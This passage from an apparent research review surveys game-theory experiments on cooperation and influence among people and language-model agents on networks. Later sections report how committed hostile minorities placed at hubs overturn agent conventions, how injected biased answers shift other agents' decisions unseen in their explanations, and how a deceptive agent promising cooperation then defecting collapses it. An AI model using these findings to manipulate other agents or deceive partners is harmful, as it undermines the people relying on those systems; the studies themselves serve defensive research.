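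None of the five studies based its payoffs on measurements of real AI systems or companies. Song and colleagues took their payoffs from an earlier model of deception. Cimpeanu and colleagues chose how strongly agents copy successful neighbours based partly on laboratory experiments with people, but companies may learn from competitors differently.

The two studies with learning agents avoid one of these assumptions, because training rather than the modeller determines how the agents behave. Their neural networks are tiny, though. The agents in the reporting game have a single hidden layer of 32 units and make one decision per episode, so they cannot discuss a task, remember an earlier audit or work out what a report is for. Researchers could test the reporting result more directly by training several copies of a language model on a shared reward and counting how often they report unsafe tasks,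 first with separate draws and then with a common one.

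## The same dilemmas played by people and by language models

In the models described so far, the modeller decides how agents choose their moves, or at least how they learn to choose. An experimenter can keep the game and the network but leave the choices to people or to language models. If the network has the effect that theory predicts, that effect probably doesn't depend on one particular update rule. If it has no effect, the players' choices may show which assumption was wrong.

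### People on fixed rings

Early laboratory experiments found no evidence that a fixed network helps people to cooperate. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) then tested the rule b/c > k on human players in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and repeats the experiment with language models. Players sat on a ring, each linked to the nearest two, four or six others. In every round, each player chose either to give up 10 points per neighbour or to give up nothing, and the choice applied to all neighbours. If the player gave up the points, each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points, depending on the version. Three of the nine combinations satisfy b/c > k: two neighbours with b/c of 4 or 6, and four neighbours with b/c of 6.

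When b/c exceeded k, cooperation stayed high and stable. Otherwise it decayed. It also decayed when the experimenters shuffled the players between rounds, so that nobody kept the same neighbours.

Cooperators also had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did whenever b/c exceeded k, and fewer otherwise. If a cooperator and a defector have the same number of neighbours, the cooperator earns more only if the share of its neighbours who cooperate exceeds the defector's share by more than c/b, which is one sixth when b/c is 6.

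The theorem predicted the right threshold, but people in a laboratory do not update their strategies as its agents do. They see their neighbours' moves, remember them and can reciprocate. A simpler calculation gives the same threshold. If cooperating persuades just one neighbour to cooperate who would otherwise have defected, the cooperator gains when b is greater than the full cost, c × k. Shuffling removes this incentive because players get new neighbours before the old ones can reciprocate. The experiment therefore supports the threshold more than it supports the process of copying and replacement from which Ohtsuki and colleagues derived it.

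Simulated players that learn from rewards instead of copying others produce part of the same pattern. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, 100 of these players cooperated more on a fixed network than on a shuffled one when each had two neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6. When the ratio was 2, the fixed network did not increase cooperation.

### What people do instead of copying the best earner

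In Santos and Pacheco's simulations, hubs greatly increased cooperation. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that looked for this effect among 1,229 people. They played on two fixed networks, a lattice where everyone had the same number of neighbours and a heterogeneous network where some had many more than others. People cooperated no more on the heterogeneous network than on the lattice.

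The players' choices suggest why. People were more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and also if they had cooperated themselves. They ignored their neighbours' earnings. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation, where "conditional" refers to the neighbours' moves and "moody" to the player's own last move. If nobody responds to earnings, a cooperating hub can't win over its neighbours by earning more than they do.

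A small calculation with invented numbers shows how topology can drop out altogether. Suppose that a player who cooperated in the last round cooperates again with probability 0.3 + 0.4x, where x is the share of its neighbours who cooperated. For a player who defected, the probability is 0.1 + 0.4x. If every player cooperates with probability p in the long run, then x also averages p, however many neighbours a player has. This gives

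p = 0.1 + 0.2p + 0.4p

so p is 0.25. A ring, a lattice, a star and a complete network all settle at 25% cooperation.

Real groups are less uniform, since some people nearly always cooperate and others nearly always defect. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) modelled such a mixture using behaviour observed in experiments. It found the same level of cooperation on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

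An earlier experiment on a lattice, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had already found this kind of mixture, with many defectors and fewer cooperators alongside a large third group. Cooperation there declined to a low level but did not vanish. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, list five regularities from experiments of this type:

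- once players have more than two neighbours, the network hardly affects how much they cooperate;
- cooperation starts high and falls to a low but nonzero level;
- players who cooperate more earn less;
- moody conditional cooperators are the largest group;
- the rest range from pure cooperators to pure defectors.

Jung and Hoey then simulated agents that mostly copied the best earner nearby and sometimes a random neighbour, and these reproduced only one of the five regularities. Agents built on a sociological theory of emotion clearly reproduced three and showed moody conditional cooperation in over two thirds of the cases, although they went on cooperating for longer than people do. Copying the best earner, the rule behind Nowak and May's result, is therefore a poor description of how people play these games.

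The two human experiments may not conflict, because Rand and colleagues compared a fixed network with a shuffled one, while Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared two fixed networks. In two of the three combinations where Rand and colleagues expected cooperation to last, each player had only two neighbours, a case that the first regularity on Jung and Hoey's list does not cover. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that population structure matters little for cooperation among people. Their experiment supports this for hubs, but it cannot rule out a benefit from keeping the same few neighbours.

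### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same rings

Han and colleagues gave Rand's game to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with eight agents in the longer games and 25 in the shorter ones, which lasted about 15 rounds. They ran each setting five times, used the same values of k and b/c, and adapted the instructions that the human players had received. The results differed from the human ones in almost every respect:

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
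|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring against shuffled players (k = 2, b/c = 6) | more cooperation on the ring | no lasting cooperation on the ring | more cooperation when shuffled |
| Effect of k and b/c | high and stable cooperation when b/c > k | about 50% in every setting | high with two neighbours, lower with more |
| Higher earners when b/c > k | cooperators | defectors | defectors |

GPT-3.5 also tended to alternate between cooperating more in one round and less in the next, which people did not do. The earnings in the last row suggest that cooperating models were not clustered enough to benefit from one another, even where b/c was high enough to sustain cooperation among people.

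It isn't clear how closely GPT-4 followed the threshold. Han and colleagues write in one passage that it tended to cooperate whenever b/c was at least k, but in another that neither model showed more than minimal sensitivity to k or b/c. They also report that GPT-4's cooperation dropped sharply in denser networks. This alone would not show that the model did not respond to its situation, because cooperating costs more in a denser network.

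In a separate test, a single model played with four neighbours whose moves were scripted. All four cooperated at first, then defectors replaced them one by one until only one cooperator was left. GPT-4 reacted by defecting more. The paper's results and discussion differ on how two other models, Claude and Mixtral, reacted. The clearest finding is that GPT-4 could respond to its neighbours' moves, but such responses did not sustain cooperation on the ring, though they may have done so among people.

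Han and colleagues began their instructions by telling the model to pretend it was a human playing a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. They also told it to collect as many points as possible and that 300 points were worth a dollar. They chose this wording because they wanted to know whether language models could stand in for people in experiments. The wording makes the results harder to interpret as evidence about self-interested AI agents, because a model that cooperates may be predicting what a person would do, or it may have calculated that cooperating will earn more points. By contrast, the prompt in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, described earlier, tells the model to maximise its own earnings.

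GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, so these results are now of historical interest. Two later studies put other language models on networks, but both changed the experimental design and relied mainly on models much smaller than the leading systems of their time.

### Agents with assigned personalities

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) had 50 agents with different personalities play the prisoner's dilemma on four networks. Each agent was a copy of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, with a prompt describing one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Unlike the players in Rand's experiment, the agents could treat each neighbour differently. Before each move, an agent read its past results with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and the share of all its neighbours that had cooperated in the last round.

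The networks differed moderately in how often both agents on a link cooperated over 20 rounds. In the table, path length is the average number of steps between two agents:

| Network | Clustering | Path length | Both cooperated | Both cooperated, without the line about neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, 4 neighbours each | 0.09 | 3.0 | 48% | 24% |
| Small-world, 10% of links redirected | 0.34 | 3.6 | 46% | 25% |
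| Small-world, 50% redirected | 0.14 | 3.0 | 37% | 25% |
| Scale-free | 0.26 | 2.5 | 42% | 23% |

The measurements in the table don't fit Qiu's explanation, which is that cooperators in the regular network protect one another in tight clusters, while the shortcuts in a small-world network let defection reach them. The regular network had the least clustering of the four, and its paths were shorter than those of the small-world network with 10% of links redirected. If the regular network had been a ring with each agent linked to its four nearest neighbours, clustering would have been 0.5 and the average path about 6.6 steps. The figures look more like those of a network that gives everyone four neighbours chosen at random, which already has plenty of shortcuts.

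The first three networks still came in the same order in every repetition. The order also held for two other random starts, for networks of 100 and 300 agents, for the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, and for the small models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. But some of the differences were tiny, such as rates of 6.3%, 5.7% and 5.1% with Qwen 2.5. With LLaMA, a new random start raised the result for the regular network from 48% to 65%, a bigger change than the largest gap between networks in the table. Regular networks may well have had a small advantage, but clustering cannot be the reason.

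Without the line about neighbours, the differences between networks disappeared, as one would expect, since an agent then sees only a set of separate two-player games. It is more surprising that the line raised cooperation so much, roughly doubling it on the regular network. The line did not mention earnings, so these agents, like people, were responding to how many of their neighbours had cooperated. Unlike people, they seemed to make little use of their history with a particular partner, since removing that history in two-player games left cooperation at about 49%.

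Most of the cooperation came from the personality prompts. In two-player games, agents with "feeling" personality types cooperated 76% of the time and those with "thinking" types 22%. Agents without a personality cooperated only 7% of the time.

The prompts also help explain Qiu's largest effect. On the scale-free network, Qiu assigned one personality to the best-connected 10% of agents and random personalities to the other 90%. When these five hubs were ESFJ, cooperation rose from 44% to 67%, and when they were ENTJ, it fell to 28%. The same pattern appeared with other random starts and in larger networks. But the ESFJ prompt includes "Value harmony and cooperation", so Qiu had in effect told the hubs to cooperate. The five hubs also take part in a large share of all the links, so their own cooperation raises the average even if no other agent changes.

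The hubs' neighbours may also have changed their behaviour, but not necessarily because the hubs set an example. Every agent could see its partner's personality type, and in the two-player games even agents with no personality of their own cooperated more with "feeling" types. A hub could therefore gain cooperation from its label before its first move. Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulation of the AI race also found that a few committed hubs could change a whole network, but there the change spread because other teams copied successful neighbours. A researcher would have to hide the labels to find out whether hubs lead by example among language models.

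### Changing who sees whom

Most of these studies vary who plays with whom and who observes whom together. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) vary only who observes whom, while ten agents always play one game as a group. An agent normally sees its own history and one anonymous fact about the group's last round, such as the size of the common pot. Each observation link also shows it the past actions of one other agent, but never that agent's payoffs. The agents cannot send messages.

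All ten are copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and all have the same instructions. The operator sets up the links after the first round and keeps them for the rest of the 20 rounds. Ilami and Heydari ran 1,080 of these episodes, 12 for each setting, across six games:

- In the discovery game, an agent takes a safe reward of 10 or pays 8 to try an unknown option, which turns out to be worth 24.
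- In the guessing game, each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers should add up to a hidden target.
- In the stag hunt, everyone earns 20 if all ten hunt the stag, but a single absence leaves the stag hunters with nothing. Hunting a hare always earns 12.
- In the public goods game, agents contribute up to 20 tokens each and the pot is worth five times what they put in, so a contributor gets back half of each token.
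- In the threshold game, contributions earn nothing until they total 800. After that, the group receives 400 in every remaining round.
- In the bar game, going to the bar earns 10 if fewer than seven agents go and loses 2 if seven or more do. Staying at home earns 1.

In the first three games, the choice that appeals to an individual agent is broadly good for the group too, but in the last three, individual and group interests conflict.

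Ilami and Heydari first added observation links at random, from none to all 90 possible. Welfare in the table is the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In the guessing game, welfare is negative because it measures distance from the target, so figures closer to zero are better.

| Game | No observation | Everyone observes everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1,823 | 2,031 |
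| Guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Bar | 192 | 125 |

Welfare rose with more observation in the first two games and fell in the last three. The stag hunt showed no significant trend. In the public goods game, the fall in welfare corresponds to a drop in average contributions from about 13 tokens to about 6, with early rounds weighted more heavily. Welfare declined less steadily in the threshold game. It fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with more, and then dropped to its lowest value when everyone observed everyone. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spread free-riding but also helped the agents reach the threshold together.

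In the logs, agents responded to the particular agents they observed. In the public goods game, when those agents had contributed one token more on average, the observer's next contribution was about 0.4 tokens higher. This imitation mainly spread low contributions in these groups, though it could just as easily have spread generosity. In the bar game, agents did the opposite of what they had seen, which that game rewards.

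### Two groups and one bridge

Ilami and Heydari then kept the number of observation links at 40 and changed only their arrangement. They compared four networks: one with hubs, one where every agent had the same number of links, one designed to mix information well (an expander), and a "barbell" of two tight groups with a single bridge between them. In the three games with conflicting interests, the barbell had the lowest average welfare:

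| Game | Hubs | Equal links | Expander | Barbell | Barbell's loss against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 | 30% |
| Threshold | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 | 13% |
| Bar | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 | 33% |

In the other three games, the arrangement made little or no difference.

The barbell, a network of two weakly joined clusters, was clearly worse than all the others only in the public goods game. In the threshold game, it was 25 points behind the network with equal links, but the uncertainty in each figure was about 130. The evidence that network structure matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that the barbell is always the worst structure. Of the networks, the one with hubs did best in all three games, but groups did at least as well with no observation at all.

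Network reciprocity would predict the opposite, since tight clusters should protect cooperators. Ilami and Heydari attribute their result to what they call local entrenchment. Their agents drift towards the behaviour they see, rather than reproducing or dying out according to their payoffs. In a tight group, agents see the same few others over and over, so low contributions take hold, and a single bridge brings in too little from outside to correct them.

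They say the results are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it, since the barbell differs from the other networks in several ways at once. Every agent, in every network, still received the anonymous summary of the group's last round, so the barbell did not cut anyone off from information about the whole group. The explanation also does not account for why the network with equal links, which mixed behaviour fastest by their own measure, came third in two of the three games.

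A more basic difference from the older models is that all ten agents shared one pot, so contributors could not keep the benefits within their cluster. Suppose five agents in one half of the barbell contribute 20 tokens each and the other five contribute nothing. The pot grows from 100 to 500, and everyone receives 50. The contributors end up with 50 each and the free-riders, who also kept their 20 tokens, with 70. If each half had its own pot, the contributors would end up with 100 each and the free-riders with 20.

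When all agents share one pot, the agent that contributes least always earns most, so copying the best earner would also have spread free-riding, whatever the observation network. The lack of selection by payoff, which Ilami and Heydari emphasise, therefore cannot by itself explain why clusters failed to protect cooperation. Network reciprocity depends on who plays with whom, which they did not vary. Their result shows that dividing agents into groups that mainly watch one another can do harm when all the agents still draw on the same resource. It doesn't show what would happen if agents also interacted mostly within their own groups.

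A company that runs many agents on a shared budget, computing cluster or customer base could be in the situation Ilami and Heydari tested, and it can usually change what its agents see more easily than whom they deal with. It would need to repeat the test with its own models before relying on these results. Ilami and Heydari used only one model, and they adjusted the games in short trial runs until information could change the outcome. This was a reasonable way to find an effect, but the size of the losses may not carry over to other settings. The losses could also become gains with a model that tended to imitate high contributions.

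### One sentence against eight networks

The network can also have a small effect compared with the prompt. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) measured both effects in a search task. Sixteen agents search a hidden grid of 101 by 101 cells, each worth between 0 and 100 points, for the cell with the highest value. In each of 15 rounds, every agent sees everything that it and its three neighbours have found so far, then picks a cell and receives its value. The task tests whether the pattern of links affects how well a group does, though it is not a social dilemma, because one agent's success takes nothing from the others.

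Mason and Watts ran the task with people in 2012. Groups did better on networks where information had fewer steps to travel, although an earlier agent-based model by Lazer and Friedman had predicted that slower networks would do better on difficult landscapes because they keep the search varied. A later study by He and colleagues used the same eight networks, whose average path length ranges from 2.2 to 3.9 steps. Its agents were copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and played 480 games under each of two prompts.

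With the standard prompt, 7,677 of the agents' 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the grid, even though the prompt told each agent that it was one of several in a network. Adding a sentence to the first round's instructions that asked each agent to choose its first cell at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points. That was more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks, which was under 3 points for every type of simulated agent tested.

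That sentence also changed whether the network affected payoffs. With the standard prompt, path length had no significant effect. With random starts, each extra step in the average path lowered the payoff by about 1.4 points, an effect in the same direction as among people. Agents that start in the same cell have no new information to share at first, so the speed at which information spreads makes no difference.

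Even with random starts, the network had an effect only in the early rounds. The language models copied a neighbour's position in 86% of their moves, compared with 54% for people. By the last round the models were typically only two or three cells apart, while human groups were still spread over about ten. The models' copying was also less useful. People who copied more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.69, but the correlation for the models was only 0.42 with random starts and 0.25 without. He and colleagues interpret this as the models copying their neighbours' positions without giving enough weight to how well those neighbours were doing.

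The comparison between the sentence and the networks is limited because all eight networks gave every agent exactly three neighbours. The experiment did not include hubs, isolated groups or a complete network, any of which might have had a larger effect. The sentence also corrected an unusually damaging habit, and He and colleagues caution that a general ranking of prompts against networks would require a different design. The result still affects how to test a group of AI agents, because a developer who compared the eight networks using only the standard prompt would have concluded that the choice of network made no difference.

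## How a hostile minority spreads its influence among language-model agents

Live experiments with large populations of language-model agents are expensive because every move requires a call to the model. To avoid most of this cost, researchers can measure how a model responds in each situation an agent can face, then simulate thousands of agents that respond with the measured probabilities. The simulation is an ordinary agent-based model, except that its decision rule comes from a language model rather than the modeller's assumptions. Researchers can use this method to study how many agents with fixed behaviour it takes to change the behaviour of a large population.

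### From one model to a large population

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the naming game. Two agents meet, and each picks one of two words. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and if they don't, both lose 50. An agent remembers which words it and its partners chose in its last five meetings. Each meeting has four possible outcomes, so a memory of zero to five meetings can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states.

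Flint and colleagues described each state to the model and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. This gave them a table of 1,365 probabilities, which they call a policy. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. The computer picks two agents at random.
2. It looks up the probability that matches each agent's memory and draws a word for each.
3. It adds the meeting to both memories and deletes the oldest one if there are more than five.

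In tests, simulated populations behaved much like populations in which the model made every choice itself. The prompt has the model predict the moves of a player who wants to maximise its own points, without specifying how many players there are or how they meet. Strictly, the policies record a model's predictions of what a self-interested player would do.

Although the players are self-interested, the naming game is not a social dilemma, because every agent does best by matching its partners. If 84% of an agent's partners use word A, choosing A earns 76 points on average and choosing B loses 26. Defection can spread in the donation game because it raises the defector's own payoff. In the naming game, agents who insist on an unpopular word earn less than everyone else, and they can influence other agents only through what those agents hear. The simulations share networks, private payoffs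 and committed agents with older models of self-interest, such as Song and colleagues' deception game, but they test how agents influence each other rather than whether agents give in to the temptation of a higher payoff.

### Groups that depart from their members' preferences

Flint and colleagues took policies from four models that newer ones have since overtaken: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. They used 11 word pairs related to social stereotypes, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young". In populations of 24 agents, the group's choice often differed from what a single agent with an empty memory would prefer. Interaction could strengthen a preference, create one where agents had none, or reverse an existing one. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

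Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, by which they mean only that the group's outcome departs from its members' initial preferences. These populations contained no hostile agents.

Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 63% of runs in the smallest of four populations, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

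In a small group, a few chance choices at the start can fill most agents' memories and determine the outcome, but in a large group such accidents cancel out. Flint and colleagues could therefore predict the outcome for large groups with a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the population average rather than to particular neighbours. The model also explained why large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more". A developer who tested one agent, or even 24, could easily have predicted the wrong outcome for 10,000.

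### Where the committed agents sit

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed agents with the same policies on four networks, with populations of 1,000 to 100,000. With 10,000 agents, the networks were:

| Network | Links per agent |
|---|---|
| Complete | 9,999 |
| Hub network (scale-free) | 4 to 100, average 8.6 |
| Near-even network | mostly 4 or 5, average 4.8 |
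| Regular random network | exactly 4 |

To test how stable a convention is, they started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word. They then made a share of the agents say the other word every time, whatever they heard. The critical share is the smallest one at which the rest of the population switched in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median over all models, word pairs and directions of change:

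| Position of the committed agents | Hub network | Near-even network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% | 15% |

Committed agents at the hubs never needed a larger share than randomly placed ones, which in turn never needed a larger share than those with the fewest links.

A calculation from the published degrees suggests that a committed hub has more influence because other agents meet it more often, not because each meeting has more effect. In the main version of the game, each interaction uses one randomly chosen link, so an agent with ten times as many links takes part ten times as often. On the hub network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, which gives them 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents also hold about 16%, and so do the 35% with the fewest links. On the near-even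 network, all three medians correspond to about 13%. This comparison uses medians, so it may not hold for every word pair. But it suggests that an operator should look at the share of interactions a group of agents takes part in, as well as the number of agents in it.

Short memories help explain how 16% of agents can overturn a convention that the other 84% follow. If an agent hears the new word from 16% of its partners, then about 3% of the time it will have heard it in at least three of its last five meetings. Some of those agents may switch, and then their own partners hear the new word more often. These switches build on one another if the minority is above the critical share, and otherwise die out.

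The number of committed agents needed varied widely around the medians. Replacing the word that a population would choose by itself usually took more committed agents than replacing the other word. With Llama, the extreme case, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to displace the less favoured word on six of the nine usable word pairs. In 15 other conditions, all with Llama, the agreement broke down without any committed agents. By contrast, 27 conditions required at least 95% of the population to be committed. In seven of these the figure was 100%, which means the committed agents failed to win over anyone.

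### Fewer links, slower agreement

Passaro and colleagues also measured how quickly populations agreed when no agents were committed. With GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, populations agreed fastest on the complete network, followed by the hub network, the near-even network and the regular one. QwQ agents with four neighbours each took up to 12 times as long on the regular network as on the complete network. With 16 neighbours each, they took at most 1.8 times as long.

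Llama did not follow this order on eight word pairs. On two of them, the complete network was fastest but the other three networks were indistinguishable. On three pairs, the network had no clear effect, and on the remaining three, the order was entirely reversed.

A small live experiment is consistent with the three models that did follow the order. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether real claims were true. With GPT-4o and the most accurate setting, the agents took an average of 5.1 rounds to agree when each had two neighbours and 3.4 when each had six. But a fixed formula combined the agents' opinions, so the speed depends partly on that formula.

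Networks that agreed quickly were often harder to switch to a new word. When committed agents were placed at random, the median share needed to replace the word that Phi-4 populations preferred was 13% on the regular network and 29% on the complete one. A likely reason is that committed agents can dominate a small neighbourhood by chance. If 13% of agents are committed and each agent has four neighbours, about one agent in 12 has at least two committed neighbours, so it encounters the new word in at least half its meetings. On a complete network, every agent encounters it from about 13% of partners.

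This pattern held in only five of the eight combinations of model and direction. It was reversed for Llama's preferred words, with medians of 31% on the regular network and 24% on the complete one. Tests on a complete network may therefore overstate or understate how well a population resists a hostile minority.

The network occasionally changed which word won. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run on the complete network and "he" won every run on the regular one.

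Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" on the complete network, but always did on the regular and near-even ones. When the simulation redrew every link before each meeting, they again failed to agree. The benefit depended on keeping the same neighbours, as in Rand and colleagues' experiment with shuffled players, although those players faced a dilemma and the simulated agents did not. Networks helped much less with "more" and "less", on which Llama agents agreed only in a tenth of runs on the smallest regular network.

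### When agents know how many contacts they have

In the naming-game policies, an agent with 100 neighbours responds to its memory exactly as an agent with four does. This assumption is safe as long as the prompt doesn't mention neighbours. Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied a case in which the prompt does mention them, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*.

Baumann and Starnini's agents decide whether to share a political post. The prompt describes a social media user who wants to maximise engagement and gives the number of accounts the user follows and how many of them support the post. The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and four posts. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of followed accounts and supporters, with up to 155 followed accounts, for a total of about two million queries per post.

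Agents with more contacts needed a smaller fraction of them to share a post before they were likely to share it too. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once 28% to 34% of them had, compared with 8% to 12% for an agent with 152 contacts.

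To turn these answers into a prediction, the simulation has to count repeated chances. An agent decides again each time another contact shares the post, and it never withdraws a post it has shared. If f₁, f₂ and so on are its probabilities of sharing at each decision, then after m contacts have shared:

Probability that the agent has shared = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With a probability of 10% at each of three decisions, the total is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

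Each cascade on a network of 1,000 agents started with randomly chosen agents who shared the post and kept sharing it. These agents behaved like a committed minority, though they were not designed to be hostile. Simulations using the measured probabilities closely matched live runs in which the language model made every decision. The match is not very surprising, because the agents had no memory and the live runs used the same prompt as the measurements. One post, about defunding the police, spread slightly earlier than the simulations predicted.

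Baumann and Starnini then averaged the responses over all numbers of contacts, so that only the fraction of supporters mattered. On a scale-free network, this version predicted that a handful of initial sharers would reach most of the population. With the full measurements, between 4% and 13% of the population had to be initial sharers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to averaging because each number of contacts counted equally, which gave agents with ten or more contacts 94% of the weight although they made up only 11% of the population. Weighting each number by how many agents had it still left an error of at least 3 percentage points for every post and network.

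Averaging could also miss a cascade. An agent with three contacts shared a post supporting gun ownership 82% of the time after one contact had shared it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. On a sparse random network, about 1.6% of agents were enough to spread this post to 73% of the population, but the averaged version did not show this jump. Averaging overestimated some cascades and underestimated others, so no fixed correction would repair both errors.

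These results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts, so the thresholds may not carry over to other models. The results still show when the two-step method can fail. If naming-game agents were told how many neighbours they had, their policies might change, and researchers would have to measure Passaro and colleagues' critical shares again. Agents with memory of earlier exchanges or information about who sent a message would need further measurements.

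### Biased answers in groups of five

Live experiments avoid this problem because the model responds to its actual input, but the groups are much smaller. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents, all running the same model. The agents predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital, with 1,000 cases for each task. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with biased ones, which were yes for every man and no for every woman, with a sexist reason attached. They then counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement.

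With Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most, the position of the biased answer mattered a great deal:

| Network | Biased answers | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | first agent | about 25% of the next agent's |
| Chain | second agent | about 32% of the next agent's |
| Star | centre | about 27% of the outer agents' |
| Star | one to three outer agents | almost none of the centre's |
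| Star | all four outer agents | about 13.5% of the centre's |
| Complete | four of the five agents | about 12% on average |

The biased source's influence depends partly on how much of an agent's information comes from it. The second agent in a chain receives answers only from the first, and an outer agent in a star receives them only from the centre. The centre receives answers from four agents, so three honest answers can outweigh a biased one.

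That cannot be the whole explanation. In the complete network with four biased agents, the fifth saw only biased answers, yet it changed its decisions less often than the second agent in a chain did. The fifth agent had already made an independent decision before it saw the others' answers, whereas agents in the chain decided only after reading their predecessor's. The agents in the complete network also chose the final answer by majority vote, while in the chain the last agent chose it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the pattern of links from the effects of the order of decisions and the vote. Having agents decide independently before they confer looks like a simple precaution for developers to take.

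The effect of injected bias depended on the model as well as the network. Gemma-4-26B resisted the bias in the complete network, but in chains its decisions tended to shift away from the biased answer. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of its final decisions in the chain without consistently following the bias. A standard measure of fairness between men and women changed little, because these shifts largely offset one another. Chataigner and colleagues also read some of Qwen3-8B's explanations and found that agents sometimes rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed their decision in the biased direction. An auditor who checked only the explanations would have missed the influence.

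### False claims in a scheduling team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies influence and conflicting aims together. It gives each agent a weight like w in the earlier examples, except that a higher weight makes the agent favour a smaller coalition over its whole team. Prompts push the models towards one aim or the other, and the models do not calculate with the weight. The researchers judge the effect from what the agents say and do.

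In the network experiment, GPT-4.1-mini agents arranged meetings while hostile agents among them repeated a false claim that one colleague was unavailable. The researchers tested a complete network, a path, a star and three kinds of random network: scale-free, small-world and one with links placed purely at random. On most of these networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, but the quality of the schedule suffered less. When each hostile agent made a claim about a different colleague, the claims spread less but did more damage to the schedule.

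A steady rise is unlike the tipping points in the naming game. One possible reason is that naming-game agents who adopt the new word keep repeating it to others, perhaps for thousands of rounds, while the scheduling agents talked only briefly before acting. Checking whether a colleague is free is also easier than deciding which of two words is correct, and Nakamura and colleagues report that verifying claims significantly reduced the spread of false ones.

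An agent's role can give it more influence than its links alone would suggest. In a hospital scenario, all the agents could talk to one another, but one of them controlled shared resources. Coalitions that included it achieved their aims more reliably than those without it.

### A player who promises and defects

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) put a deceptive player into a stag hunt with four language models. Before each round, every player sends a one-word message. As in Ilami and Heydari's version, players catch the stag only if they all hunt it. Here the stag is worth 10 to each player, and a hare is worth 3. The deceptive player always announces "stag" but hunts a hare. The main experiment used Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models and ran 20 five-round games per condition.

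Without a deceiver, all four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. One deceiver reduced this to zero, but only because the rules require everyone to take part. The other players' choices are more informative. They chose to hunt the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth, even though hunting a hare would have earned them more from the start.

Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on the stag for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42 points per round. Qwen and Llama kept trying and averaged 0.45. El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types, but GPT-4o, which they added in further tests, behaved differently depending on group size. In groups of four, it gave up in all 27 games where it was not the deceiver, but in groups of five and six it did so in only 10 of 27.

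In this game, a player who switches to hunting a hare while the other three hunt the stag earns 3 instead of 10, so nobody gains by exploiting cooperators. The models that stopped cooperating were protecting themselves.

El Mir and colleagues also limited whose messages each player could see. In a star, the outer players saw only the centre's message. Honest players in the star chose the stag 24% of the time with no deceiver, 28% with a deceiver on the outside, and 13% with one at the centre. A deceiver on the outside therefore seems to have done little additional harm, while one at the centre roughly halved cooperation.

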